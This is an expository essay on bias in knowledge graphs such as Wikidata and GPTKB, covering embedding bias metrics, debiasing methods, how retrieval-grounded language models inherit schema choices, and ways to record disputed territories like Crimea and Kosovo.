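| homekeeper | female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| nurse | female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

The scores mostly follow the counts, but "banker" scored higher than "priest" even though a larger share of the priests were men. The team could not say why, because each person in the graph has so many other links.

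Another of their exceptions is less convincing. "Publisher" leaned towards "Jewish" over "African American", although Wikidata had 16 Jewish publishers and 18 African American ones. But it had 1,588 people labelled Jewish and 16,280 labelled African American, so publishers were proportionally about nine times as common among the Jewish people. "Restaurateur" is a better example because it also leaned towards "Jewish", although restaurateurs were rarer in that group both in number (1 against 21) and as a share. With only one Jewish restaurateur in the data, however, this could easily be chance.

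These associations could bias the programs that use them. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a system that checks new facts before adding them to a knowledge base. It would be less likely to accept that a woman is a politician than that a man is one.

### How far the results depend on the country and the algorithm

In *Diversity matters*, Das, Guda and colleagues (2023) tested how stable such measurements are. They trained embeddings on 22 million Wikidata statements from 13 countries and regions, then applied the 2019 metric to each place separately.

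The algorithms barely agreed on which occupations were the most male or most female. The study measured the overlap between two lists by dividing the number of occupations on both by the number on at least one. For the United States, the top-20 lists from TransE and ComplEx had an overlap of 0.00 for both genders. For Kenya, the lists of the 80 most male occupations had an overlap of 0.70, but the data included only 100 occupations for Kenya, so two random lists of 80 would score about 0.67.

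Rare occupations may explain part of the disagreement, because a vector trained on only a few statements is unreliable under any algorithm. The Amazon team left out most occupations with fewer than 20 people, whereas Das and colleagues included any occupation with at least one man and one woman in the country.

The lists also differed between countries. The ComplEx list included "sitarist" for India and "Islamic jurist" for Arabia. The study attributes this to cultural differences, but its formula suggests that the ComplEx lists differed only because some occupations were missing from some countries' data. A ComplEx score is linear in the person's vector, and the study trained one set of embeddings for all 13 places. If it applied the formula as printed, the nudge changed the score for "sitarist" by the same amount for every person in every country. This doesn't apply to the study's TransE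 results, which used a distance instead of a dot product.

The choice of metric also affects which property appears most biased. *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs* (Keidar, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) compared three metrics and four algorithms on a Freebase dataset. On the two metrics based on predicting people's professions, nationality showed more bias than gender or language under every algorithm. On the Amazon metric, gender was the most biased property for two algorithms and language for the other two.

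The newer *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata* (Das and Soni, 2025) reports a more stable pattern. Das and Soni hid the occupations of half the people in 21 countries and regions and trained a classifier to recover them. With the TransE algorithm, it recognised 90% of men's true occupations and 86% of women's. The gap was wider with one other algorithm (90% and 81%) and absent with another. Das and Soni also grouped the countries by how many occupations favoured each gender. The groups roughly matched the Global North and the Global South under all four algorithms.

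That pattern may partly reflect the amount of data. The study added up occupations to describe each country, so without an adjustment for size, countries with more occupations get larger totals. One algorithm's "northern" group included Brazil but not New Zealand, Israel or South Korea. Eight of that group's ten members also appear in the 2023 study, where they are the eight places with the most occupations.

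Kraft and Usbeck found little checking against real-world data in the 18 papers they surveyed. The exception was Du and colleagues (2022), who switched a person's gender in the data, retrained the whole model and compared its errors. Their scores correlated with the gender balance of occupations in the US census.

### Attempts to remove the bias

One method, which Bourli and Pitoura used in 2020, is to find the direction that separates "male" from "female" and remove it from every occupation's vector. In the worked example, engineer changes from (3, 5) to (4, 4) and nurse from (6, 0) to (3, 3). Moving the person's vector towards "male" then changes neither score.

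That result is perfect on the metric, but the method almost guarantees it. Other statements still carry information about gender. Keidar and colleagues found that given names were strongly associated with predicted professions in a Wikidata dataset, and Wikidata's bots had used the same names to guess people's gender. Kraft and Usbeck cite a similar criticism of work on word embeddings, that such methods can hide a bias without removing it.

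They also describe several other approaches:

- Radstok and colleagues added more women to the training data. The model then predicted more women, but its predictions moved further from the actual proportions.
- Du and colleagues added artificial statements, with inconsistent results. Removing the statements that contributed most to the bias worked better than removing statements at random.
- The Amazon team's 2020 follow-up trained the model to give every value of a sensitive attribute, such as each religion, an equal score. Some bias remained, probably because related facts still revealed the attribute.
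- Arduini and colleagues trained a filter against a second program that tried to guess people's gender. The guesses fell to nearly chance level, while predictions of occupation stayed as accurate as before.

The last result is encouraging, but a larger comparison found that improving fairness usually reduced accuracy. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, tested seven fairness methods on models that predict something about a person partly from the people linked to them. On data from the knowledge base YAGO, FairDrop cut the gap between Western and non-Western people from 24.4 to 12.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 69.9% to 61.6%.

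The Wikidata results show why accuracy and fairness conflict. The task was to predict who was a politician, and a model counted as fair if it gave that label to equal shares of men and women. In the labelled data, 77% of the men and 21% of the women were politicians, so a perfectly accurate model would have had a gap of 56 percentage points. In one standard set-up, an ordinary model had a gap of only 2 points and 67.1% accuracy. But calling everyone a politician would have given about 66.8% accuracy and no gap, so the model was fair mainly because it had learned very little. FairSIN, a method designed to reduce bias, raised accuracy to 73.0% but widened the gap to 21 points.

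People also disagree about what removing bias should achieve. Every US president so far has been a man, and a knowledge graph that records this is accurate. Kraft and Usbeck object to using that record to infer who could become president. Keidar and colleagues note that whether to remove gender information depends on the task, since it can be valuable for a medical diagnosis. They also cite a warning that debiasing follows social norms and could turn into censorship.

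### Where the schema makes a difference

Most of these results concern who is in the data. Wikidata has 24 male bankers for every female one, and changing its categories would not alter this ratio. Changing the schema could alter some of the other results.

"Nun" was the most female occupation in the 2019 study partly because Wikidata has a separate value for women in religious orders. If editors merged nuns and monks into "member of a religious order", much as they merged "brother" and "sister" into "sibling", the new occupation would probably be far from the top of the list, even though the number of nuns would be the same.

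A more serious case is "terrorist", which Wikidata accepted as an occupation. In the comparison of religions, the occupation leaned towards Islam over Catholicism, with 37 Muslims and one Catholic. Kraft and Usbeck treat ontologies themselves as a source of bias, and one of their examples is whether to classify someone as a terrorist or a protester. A government may consider "terrorist" a plain description of someone who bombed civilians, while supporters consider that person a resistance fighter. If Wikidata instead recorded convictions, with the court and date, "terrorist" could not appear in a ranking of occupations. A model might still associate a religion with the convictions, but anyone checking the data could see which court made each judgment.

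The schema also matters for gender values, and all the embedding studies in the survey used only two. Fisher and colleagues describe fixed gender labels as a limit of knowledge graphs that any metric inherits. This is only partly right, because Wikidata had other values by then and the formula accepts any pair, such as "non-binary" and "female". The main obstacle is that a few hundred people are too few to produce a reliable vector for a value. A trans woman's record helps shape the vector for "female" or a separate one for "transgender female", depending on which value it uses. The "subclass of" link between the two values doesn't solve this separation, because TransE treats the link as one statement among millions.

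Missing properties also limit what researchers can test. Sasaki's data from YAGO and DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia, had no gender field, so the study compared nationalities instead. Even in the Wikidata dataset, only 8% of 1.1 million people had both a usable gender label and a usable occupation label. Editors rarely record ethnicity, so a model learns about it mostly from the groups they choose to label.

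The two studies by country similarly depend on "country of citizenship". They selected people whose item lists the modern state under that property, so someone recorded only as a citizen of the Soviet Union would be missing from the Russian data.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a schema. Keidar and colleagues trained several algorithms on the same graph, which helps to separate the algorithm's influence from the graph's, but not the influence of the graph's categories from that of its facts. To separate those, researchers would need to store the same facts under two schemas and train a model on each. An easy first test would be to merge "monk" and "nun" in a copy of Wikidata.

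## How a language model that looks facts up inherits the schema

In what engineers call grounding, a system first retrieves data, and the model answers from that data as well as from what it learned in training. This gives the model access to recent facts and can reduce the number of facts it invents, but its answers then depend on the knowledge base's categories as well as its facts. If Wikidata's editors merged "monk" and "nun" tomorrow, a chatbot that looks facts up in Wikidata could give a different answer the same day, while a model trained on an older copy would not change.

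### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which countries border Serbia. A typical system goes through five steps, and the schema can affect each of them:

1. Match the question to an item. The system has to find Serbia, and later its neighbours. A knowledge base may have one item for Kosovo, or one for the republic and another for the Serbian province, with different facts on each.
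2. Choose the properties. Here the right one is "shares border with". If the question were about a Kurdish novelist's nationality, the alias "nationality" could lead the system to "country of citizenship", and the answer might be Sweden.
3. Write a query or fetch the item's statements. To keep only countries, the query looks for neighbours in the class "sovereign state" or any class below it. As with trans women in a search for women, a single "subclass of" link can decide whether Kosovo is on the list.
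4. Turn the results into text. Wikidata returns item numbers, so the system replaces them with labels. If it takes country names from ISO instead, the model will read "Taiwan, Province of China".
5. Answer. The model combines the text with what it learned in training. If the developer has told it to use only the retrieved facts, it cannot add anything that the earlier steps left out.

Serbia has eight neighbours whether or not Kosovo counts as a country. If it does, Kosovo is one of the eight. If Kosovo is part of Serbia, the eighth is Albania. But if the border statements treat Kosovo as separate and the class "sovereign state" leaves it out, a query for sovereign states bordering Serbia returns only seven. Neither Serbia's government nor Kosovo's would accept that list, yet the model would have no indication from it that a name is missing.

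### What the short query leaves out

In Wikidata, a dispute that editors have carefully recorded is most likely to disappear when a program writes its query. Programs query Wikidata in a language called SPARQL, which offers a short and a long way to request most facts. Take an invented island that two invented countries claim. Its item has two statements for "country" (P17):

| Country | Rank | Disputed by | Source |
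|---|---|---|---|
| Norland | preferred | Sudmark | Treaty of 1921 |
| Sudmark | normal | Norland | Constitution of Sudmark |

This is the short query, with the island's name in place of its item number, followed by the result:

```
SELECT ?country WHERE {
  wd:Tern_Island  wdt:P17  ?country .
}

Result:   Norland
```

The prefix "wdt" limits the query to the best-ranked value, here the preferred one, and leaves out qualifiers and references. The model therefore receives "Tern Island, country, Norland" in the same form as "Sicily, country, Italy".

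The long query goes through the statements themselves:

```
SELECT ?country ?rank ?disputedBy ?source WHERE {
  wd:Tern_Island  p:P17  ?statement .
  ?statement  ps:P17         ?country ;
              wikibase:rank  ?rank .
  OPTIONAL { ?statement  pq:P1310  ?disputedBy . }
  OPTIONAL { ?statement  prov:wasDerivedFrom/pr:P248  ?source . }
}

Result:   Norland   preferred   Sudmark   Treaty of 1921
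          Sudmark   normal      Norland   Constitution of Sudmark
```

Giving both statements the same rank would not fix the short query, which would then return "Norland" and "Sudmark" with no explanation. It might also return two countries for Saint Martin, a Caribbean island that France and the Netherlands divide without dispute.

The long query also has drawbacks. Whoever writes it has to know which qualifiers to request, so this one would miss a dispute that an editor had recorded in some other way. It also returns deprecated statements, which the program has to recognise and filter out. The short query is a sensible default for most questions, such as one about a city's population, but it presents a contested claim as plain fact. Google's Jerusalem panel showed a result of this kind, although outsiders don't know what query produced it.

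### Connecting models to knowledge graphs

Developers can now connect a model to Wikidata without building the whole system themselves. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that develops Wikidata's software, launched the Wikidata Embedding Project on 1 October 2025. The project turns entries into embeddings, so that a system can find an item by meaning even if the question uses different words. It initially supported searches in English, French and Arabic. The Verge's *Wikimedia wants to make it easier for you and AI developers* (2025) reports that the project had converted 30 million entries, about a quarter of Wikidata at the time. A search by meaning cannot find entries that have not been converted.

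The launch announcement, Wikimedia Deutschland's *Toward Reliable Generative AIs* (2025), promises answers that are more reliable, transparent, current and equitable. It describes Wikidata's content as "verified data", but more than a quarter of statements had no reference in the last overall count. Its claim of transparency is that developers can name Wikidata as their source. That helps, but a reader who wants to know who says Tern Island belongs to Norland needs the source for that statement. The announcement doesn't mention ranks or qualifiers.

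The project also supports the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside tools that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. At WikidataCon, Saadé (2025), who manages the project, presented a Wikidata server that uses the protocol. The server lets a model search for items, explore properties, retrieve relationships and run SPARQL queries. One aim is to prevent wrong assumptions about Wikidata's structure. For example, a model looking for plumbers could check how Wikidata describes people and then search for people whose "occupation" is "plumber" instead of for instances of "plumber". This should make models better at following the schema, but it won't necessarily make them notice that people disagree with it.

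Scientific databases are getting similar connections. Rose, Good and colleagues (2026), in *mcp-proto-okn*, describe a server that lets an AI assistant inspect a graph's schema, expand a term through an ontology and query several graphs together. *Making Mathematical Knowledge Explainable, Accessible and Interoperable Through Large Language Model Integration* (2026) describes how best to explain a schema to a model as an open question, and cites a test in which plain-language descriptions helped models choose between data sources more than structured metadata did. If that holds for schemas, a sentence warning that "sovereign state" leaves out some self-governing places might help a model more than another formal rule would.

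### Experiments on disputed territories

The experiments closest to this problem test how models answer questions about disputed territories. *This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduces BorderLines, a dataset built from an English Wikipedia list of disputes. It covers 251 territories, with a question about each in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all. A typical question is whether Ceuta, a Spanish city on the coast of Africa, is a territory of Spain or Morocco.

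The researchers checked how often a model named the country that controls the territory, and whether the language of the question made a difference. GPT-4, which had nothing to look up, named the controlling country 76.9% of the time in that country's language and 63.2% of the time in the other claimants' languages. The bias score is the gap divided by the second figure:

```
(76.9 − 63.2) / 63.2  =  0.217, or about 22%
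```

A score of zero means that the language made no difference on average. The score fell to about 10% when the researchers told GPT-4 to answer as a UN peacekeeper, and rose to about 34% when they told it to answer as a citizen of the country whose language they were using.

BorderLines has a schema of its own. It takes its definition of a country from ISO 3166, which has no code for Kosovo, so a strict reading would exclude Kosovo's dispute with Serbia. It lists one controller for each territory, or "unknown" for the 90 territories without a single controller. The models also had to pick one country. If a model answered that Russia controls Crimea but that most governments consider it Ukrainian, the score would count only "Russia".

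In a follow-up study, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2024) added retrieval by giving models the ten Wikipedia passages that best matched each of 720 questions. In one condition all the passages were in the language of the question, and in another they could be in any language relevant to the dispute.

Retrieval reduced the bias towards the country whose language the question was in, and passages from several languages reduced it most. For Command-R, which was trained to use retrieved text, the bias score fell from 28.7 without retrieval to 12.2 with passages in one language and 5.9 with passages in several. Passages in the question's language had a mixed effect on consistency, meaning how often a model gives the same answer in different languages. They raised Command-R's score from 64.2 to 74.3 but lowered GPT-4o's from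 79.9 to 77.2 and GPT-4o-mini's from 78.6 to 71.7. Passages from several languages raised consistency.

People who ask in English may get little of this benefit. Even when the search could draw on several languages, about 94% of the passages it found for English questions were in English.

The study also shows that retrieved text can override what a model learned. GPT-4o-mini's answers on Crimea favoured Russia without retrieval, but switched to Ukraine when it was given passages that mostly supported Ukraine's position. In another test, the researchers deliberately gave the models passages in a different language from the question, and the bias reversed. Both results suggest that whoever selects the passages has a lot of influence over the answer.

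*Improving Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Language Models through Dialectic Reasoning Argumentations* (Ranaldi, Ranaldi and colleagues, 2025) tests a procedure for handling conflicting passages. The model extracts the relevant points, explains why they matter, weighs the opposing arguments and then gives a short answer. On English questions from BorderLines, GPT-4o agreed with the dataset's answer 75% of the time without retrieval, 85% with ordinary retrieval and 100% with the procedure.

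The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. The percentages are all consistent with a sample of only 20 questions, and the dataset counts the country in control as the correct answer. The procedure may therefore have taught the model to weigh both sides and then name whichever country controls the territory. That will satisfy people who think control settles the matter but not those who consider the territory occupied, and the short final answer leaves no room for their objection.

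All these experiments retrieved passages of text, and a passage can describe both claims in a way that a single value cannot. Wikidata uses the same item for Tern Island in every language, so a model that looks the island up there would probably answer more consistently across languages than one that reads different Wikipedia editions. If the item's statement reflected only Norland's claim, the model would repeat that claim in every language.

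### Can the model supply the missing context?

A capable model may not need the qualifier, because its training data included a great deal about Kosovo and Crimea. It can add that their status is disputed even if the query returned only the value.

In 2023, GPT-4 was already adding notes about territorial disputes, even though the researchers had told it to be concise and choose one country. When asked about Crimea in Russian, it chose Russia but noted that Ukraine's claim is internationally recognised. When asked in Ukrainian, it chose Ukraine and added that the annexation was illegal. In Hebrew and Arabic, it assigned the Golan Heights to Israel but noted that other countries recognise the area as Syrian. Today's models are far more capable and can run a second query if the first result looks incomplete, so they probably add such notes more often.

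Added context is not a reliable remedy. It may also favour a side, and a model can use even a neutral passage to support one. In the 2024 study, GPT-4o received the same neutral English passage about the Spratly Islands, which six governments claim. It cited the passage in support of Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese and in support of China when asked in Chinese. Notes also fit badly into some answers, such as when someone wants the number of countries in Europe for a spreadsheet and the model has to give one number.

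A model that looks up a fact can add only the context it has already learned, and most contested entries are not famous. Every current model can explain the dispute over Kosovo, but none could explain that bots had guessed James M. Smith's gender from his first name. The model would receive "sex or gender: male", which looks like any other fact, and only the item's history would show where it came from.

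### When a model writes the knowledge base

Models also write knowledge bases. The largest example is GPTKB, which researchers in Dresden and elsewhere build entirely from the output of OpenAI's models. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes the method. The first version started from one subject, the American engineer Vannevar Bush. The program prompted a model for facts about Bush, each in the form of subject, property and value. It then prompted the model about each name that appeared among the values, and repeated the process. This produced 101 million statements and 4,715 classes in 27 hours, for $3,500. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the next version, which cost $14,000 to build from the more capable GPT-4.1.

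In these early versions, each name for a place could become a separate entry with its own class. GPTKB classed *Kosovo* as a "partially recognized state" and *Kosovo\**, with the asterisk that EU documents use to point to a footnote on its status, as a "territory in the Balkans". The entry for *the Republic of Kosovo* was classed as a "country" in an older copy, and the entry for *Kosovo and Metohija*, the Serbian government's name, was classed as a "region". Taiwan was likewise a "province" under *Taiwan Province* and a "sovereign state (disputed)" under *Republic of China (Taiwan claims)*.

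Although these copies come from different versions, the class tends to match the views of the people who use the name. A chatbot that searched such a database for the user's own words would tell someone who wrote "Kosovo and Metohija" that it was a region and someone who wrote "the Republic of Kosovo" that it was a country, without telling either of them that Kosovo's status is disputed.

It's hard to say whose categories these are. The wording presumably reflects the books, articles and websites in the model's training data, but no editor proposed "partially recognized state" and there is no discussion page where anyone can challenge it. The researchers also influenced the result through their prompts. The prompt for a later version, which GPTKB's *Chinese Taipei* reproduces, requires at least one "instanceOf" statement for every subject and doesn't request dates, sources or the names of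 people who disagree. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the original GPTKB paper, acknowledges that different prompts would produce a different knowledge base.

The researchers then used software to merge classes and properties with similar names, which introduced more errors. GPTKB's *Taiwan (claimed by PRC)* lists Taiwan as an instance of "farmer". Half of the ten names in the list of countries that recognise Kosovo are wrong: China, India, Russia, Serbia and Spain. All nine countries that GPTKB's *Kosovo declaration of independence (2008)* lists under "recognizedBy" have refused to recognise Kosovo, and two of them, Russia and Serbia, also appear under "opposedBy". The model may well have produced a correct list under a property such as "not recognized by", which the software then merged with the similarly named "recognized by". If so, one careless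 decision about the schema turned true statements into false ones. GPTKB's *Kosovo–European Union relations* correctly lists Spain among the EU members that do not recognise Kosovo, so a chatbot's answer about Spain would depend on which entry it found.

Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*, checked version 1.5 and judged about 75% of sampled statements true. Politics had the highest error rate, 27.3%, which they link to polarised political debate. That rate would fit a sample of 11 statements with three false, so it may be weak evidence for their explanation.

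The audit found that GPTKB had two classes for people, "person" with 1,061,852 members and "human" with 138,840, so a query for "human" would miss almost nine-tenths of the people. GPTKB also had "transgender woman" as a separate gender value, much as Wikidata does. The label "African-American" appeared almost exclusively on people whose ethnicity was relevant to their fame, such as civil rights activists and jazz musicians, so the unstated majority is a problem here too.

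GPTKB had more statements with the value "female" (196,000) than "male" (168,000), but it gave a gender for only about 22% of people. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the higher female count to deliberate debiasing by the model's developers. But if writers mention gender more often when the subject is a woman, a model that learned from them could produce the same pattern without any debiasing.

*GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) addressed the problem of duplicate names. Whenever the model mentions something, the system shows it the closest existing entries and has it choose a match or create a new entry. People who checked a sample of the statements found 94.5% of them true. But deciding that two names mean the same thing can be a political judgment. When "Chinese Taipei", the name under which Taiwan competes at the Olympics, first came up, the five candidates were the Philippines,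 Japan, the East China Sea, Wuhan and Guam. Taiwan was not among them, so the system created a separate entry.

That entry is more nuanced than a typical database record. Its classes are "euphemistic name" and "political designation", and the model made up properties to report both opinions of the name. Under "perceivedBySomeAs" it has "undermining Taiwan sovereignty", and under "perceivedByOthersAs" it has "pragmatic way to participate internationally". A person reading the page learns that the name is disputed, but someone writing a program to query the database would have to guess that these properties exist among its more than 207,000. The entry doesn't identify who holds either view. It also wrongly links the "Republic of China government" to the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's political parties.

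Hu and colleagues also connected GPTKB 2.0 to a program that answers questions in plain English. To answer "What is Budapest known for?", the program finds the entry for Budapest and the property "notableFor", then writes and runs a query. Users can inspect every step, including the prompt behind each fact. This improves transparency, but users can trace a fact only to a model's output, not to a treaty or a newspaper. A second model that looks facts up in GPTKB 2.0 therefore gets both the facts and their categories from the first model.

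Making categories this way is getting easier. *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) describes a website where anyone can build such a knowledge base by choosing a model, topic, language and prompts. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a system that generated 4,216 new classes for Schema.org's vocabulary, which had 1,143. The system uses Wikidata to check whether each suggestion is a class, so Wikidata's confusion between classes and instances can affect which suggestions are kept. *TaxCE* (2026), a similar tool, comes with a warning that its category names may be culturally skewed and that people should review them before use.

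### A test with two schemas

Researchers often overstate the evidence that knowledge graphs influence AI answers. Kronk calls it well established that biases in a knowledge graph spread to AI systems that train on it or look facts up in it, but the audit didn't test this. Iliadis and Gonzalez write more cautiously that algorithms "may" reinforce Wikidata's biases. Kronk also cites an analysis in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini quoted or paraphrased Wikipedia in 58% of answers to factual questions, which is evidence that they use Wikipedia's text but doesn't show that Wikidata's categories affect their answers.

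The short query drops qualifiers by design, and moving a class changes which items a query returns, so these parts of the link need no experiment. Experiments have shown that retrieved text can change a model's answer about a disputed territory. How often a schema changes the answers people receive is still a matter of inference, because nobody seems to have measured it or counted how often AI systems use the short query.

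A direct test would keep the items, the facts and the model the same and change only the schema:

1. Copy the Wikidata items for 50 disputed and 50 undisputed places, and add 50 invented places that no model can have learned about.
2. Make two versions. In one, "state with limited recognition" falls under "sovereign state". In the other, it doesn't.
3. Connect the same model to each version, with the same instructions, and ask the same questions in several languages. Some should be about one place, and others should require a list or a number.
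4. Run every question several times on each version, because a model's answers vary even when nothing has changed.
5. Ask people from both sides of each real dispute to judge the answers without telling them which version produced them.

If 30% of answers differed between the two versions, and 8% differed between repeated runs on the same version, the change of schema would account for roughly 22 percentage points. The invented places would test whether a capable model can fill in the context. If the schema changed answers about them but not about Kosovo or Taiwan, the model's own knowledge would be supplying what the schema left out.

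Researchers could use the same data to compare the short query with the long one and see how much the loss of qualifiers matters. Comparing plain statements with attributed ones would be harder, because the attributed version contains more information. To separate the two effects, researchers could add a third version that gives the same information in a sentence of ordinary text. With 150 places, three languages, five runs and two versions, each type of question would need 4,500 answers, which a model could produce in an afternoon, though judging them fairly would take much longer.

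## Ways to record a disagreement, and what they cost

A knowledge base can often record a dispute without deciding who is right. Editors can list the rival values, mark one as the default, name the people who hold each view, or keep each source's data separate. Crimea is a good test of these methods because Russia and Ukraine both claim it.

Russian forces took control of Crimea in early 2014, and Russia annexed it that March after a referendum. Russia's government says Crimea's people chose to rejoin Russia. Ukraine's government says Russia occupied part of Ukraine and held an illegal vote there. On 27 March the UN General Assembly described the referendum as "having no validity", in a resolution quoted in *The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023).

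The Russian and Ukrainian accounts of Crimea have not converged. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) used a language model to compare state media coverage with the country labels removed. Russian outlets reported 96–97% support for "reunification" and gave Crimea's leader, Sergey Aksyonov, his official title, while Ukrainian outlets called him the head of a "puppet government".

A database with a single country field can list only one country for a disputed territory. The University of Sydney's *Crimea* record has "Russian Federation" in that field, above the line "Locational Certainty: High confidence". The rating presumably concerns where the peninsula is, but readers could easily take it to cover the country as well.

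Wikidata's editors have more options. In 2024, the infobox on Wikimedia Commons' *Crimea* page, which draws on Wikidata, described the peninsula as "disputed between Ukraine (de jure) and Russia (de facto)", meaning Ukrainian in law and Russian in practice. That description is free text, so a query for the country does not return it. The country statements below illustrate each method and do not reproduce Wikidata's own, which editors can change at any time.

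### Two values, ranks and qualifiers

The simplest method is to enter both countries:

```
Crimea   country   Ukraine    normal rank
Crimea   country   Russia     normal rank

Plain query returns:   Ukraine, Russia
```

If a knowledge base simply lists both Russia and Ukraine as Crimea's country, readers can't tell from the entry whether the two countries dispute the territory or share rule over it. A program that adds up populations by country will also count Crimea's roughly two million people twice.

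OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, uses this method. *Crimea in OpenStreetMap* (Zverik, 2014) describes a truce that its Russian and Ukrainian contributors agreed on in March 2014. The project's Data Working Group, which handles disputes between contributors, then decided to keep Crimea inside both countries' boundaries and mark it as disputed. In the decision, which the OpenStreetMap Foundation published, the group admits that this is "not a good long-term solution" and may cause problems for people who use the data.

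In November 2018 the group switched to a rule based on control, which would have left Crimea only in Russia. The foundation reversed that decision without explaining why, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *WikiProject Crimea*. In a June 2026 comment on OpenStreetMap, a contributor confirmed that Crimea was still in both countries, in reply to someone who thought the map labelled it as Russian and called this scandalous.

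Ranks allow editors to keep both values but return only one by default:

```
Crimea   country   Ukraine    preferred rank
Crimea   country   Russia     normal rank

Plain query returns:   Ukraine
```

Deciding which value deserves the higher rank is difficult. A definition on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track software problems, reserves the "preferred" rank for the most current statement or the one that best represents consensus. For a city's population, these are usually the same. For Crimea they can differ, because Russia's control is more recent and Ukraine's claim has wider international support. Wikidata's help page on statements leaves disputes to "community consensus", meaning agreement among Wikidata's editors.

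Deprecating one of the values would be harsher. Wikidata's help page on ranks gives the theory that the Earth is the centre of the cosmos as an example of a deprecated claim. The governments of Ukraine and Russia would each put the other's claim in the same category.

Qualifiers can explain why there are two values:

```
Crimea   country   Ukraine    statement disputed by: Russia
Crimea   country   Russia     start: 2014; statement disputed by: Ukraine

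Plain query returns:   Ukraine, Russia
```

Someone reading the item now learns who disagrees with whom, but a plain query omits the explanation, as it did for Tern Island. Dates also need care, because an editor who tidied up the Ukrainian statement by adding an end date of 2014 would concede Russia's case.

### Putting the claimant in the statement

Another method is to use properties that attribute a judgment to whoever made it. Wikidata's "designated as terrorist by" is one of these. A database that puts Hezbollah in a class of terrorist organisations adopts the American view of it over the Iranian one. A statement that the United States designated Hezbollah as terrorist is one that American and Iranian officials could both accept. For Crimea, attributed statements might look like this:

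```
Crimea   controlled by            Russia
Crimea   claimed by               Russia
Crimea   claimed by               Ukraine
Crimea   annexation rejected by   UN General Assembly

Plain query for "country" returns:   nothing
```

These statements survive copying better than qualifiers do, because the claimant is part of the statement. They also separate control from legal claims, much as a field for gender modality would separate two facts that Wikidata combines in "transgender female". But someone looking up Crimea's country has to find these properties and then decide which one answers the question.

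The method also depends on keeping the properties distinct. GPTKB, for example, recorded Russia as the controlling country of Crimea's southern coast. Its software then merged similar properties and filed the statement under "countryDeJure", which GPTKB defines as the legally recognised country. The merge turned an accurate record of who controls the coast into a legal judgment that Ukraine rejects.

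Museums have a more elaborate way to record disagreements over who painted a work. In CIDOC CRM, the museum standard that LINCS adopted, each attribution can be an event with its own date and the name of the person who made it. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata Cultural Heritage records*, by Di Pasquale, Pasqual and colleagues, gives the example of the painting *Girl Reading a Letter at an Open Window*. The painting's record has separate events for the attributions to Rembrandt in the 18th century, to de Hooch in 1821 and to Vermeer in 1860, the last with the name of the critic who proposed it. Limbaugh and Beverley's records of who recognises Taiwan are similar.

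A database can also keep each source's data apart:

```
Data set from Ukraine's government    Crimea   country   Ukraine
Data set from Russia's government     Crimea   country   Russia

Plain query returns:   whatever is in the data set searched
```

OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists from many governments, labels each value with its source. Its *Statements* page for one address shows that "Crimea, Crimea" came from the US Treasury's list. Sources don't have to be reconciled before they are stored, but someone still has to decide which values to display. Europeana, a collection of about 50 million digitised items from European museums, libraries and archives, can store conflicting versions of a record. Di Pasquale and colleagues report that its public pages do not show the conflicting statements, and that it has no mechanism for determining which version readers see.

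### A different map in each country

Companies that need one answer per user can vary it by location. In 2019, after pressure from Russia's government, Apple began showing Crimea as part of Russia to users there. Users everywhere else saw a peninsula that belonged to no country, as Newcomb (2019) reported in Fortune. Applied to a database, Apple's rule would work like this:

```
Query from Russia returns:             Russia
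Query from anywhere else returns:      no country
```

Under this arrangement, Russians saw their government's position but Ukrainians did not see theirs. Yandex, a Russian technology company, was more even-handed in 2014, when it had one map for Russians and another for Ukrainians.

Silicon UK's *Is Crimea Part Of Russia?* reports that Ilya Kostunov, a Russian member of parliament, proposed that social networks let Crimea's residents choose their own country. That would respect how each resident identifies but would not help a network decide how to describe Crimea to anyone else.

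Showing different versions in different countries, as Google Maps does with borders, helps a company obey local laws but can leave users unaware of the disagreement. No other method can hide a dispute from nearly everyone involved in it. GPT-4's answers had a similar but unplanned effect in 2023, when they switched between Russia and Ukraine depending on the language of the question.

A knowledge base can record a disagreement by showing the conflicting versions together. On the Wikimedia Commons page for Crimea, the Russian caption describes a federal subject of Russia, while the German caption describes an autonomous republic within Ukraine. The captions contradict each other, but anyone who reads both languages can see how.

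### How Wikidata's editors use these tools

Di Pasquale and colleagues measured how often editors use ranks, qualifiers and unknown values to mark statements as something less than plain fact. They collected Wikidata's entries for works of art, texts, films and recordings, and compared them with entries for stars and galaxies and with a random sample:

| Entries | Statements | Share marked in one of these ways |
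|---|---|---|
| Films, recordings and other audiovisual works | 17.1 million | 0.29% |
| Paintings, sculptures and other visual art | 12.9 million | 1.77% |
| Books, manuscripts and other texts | 4.6 million | 0.37% |
| Stars | 27.5 million | 27.42% |
| Galaxies | 14.4 million | 5.00% |
| Random sample | 61.8 million | 1.78% |

Most of the marked statements about stars are superseded or less favoured measurements, especially of brightness, kept on record beside a better one, so they are not evidence that astronomers disagree much more than art historians do.

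The figure for visual art also overstates disagreement. Of its 227,218 marked statements, 107,653 have the qualifier "circa", nearly all of them presumably for approximate dates, and another 106,521 have an unknown value, often for the artist. That leaves about 13,000, or 0.1% of all statements about visual art, and some of those are just alternative pictures of the same work.

Wikidata seems to be missing many disputes, judging by a comparison with the RKD, a Dutch art-history institute. Scholars have discarded about 8.6% of the attributions in the RKD's image collection. Among Wikidata's paintings from the 17th to the 20th century, excluding those linked to the RKD, only 448 of 340,661 attributions (0.13%) were discarded.

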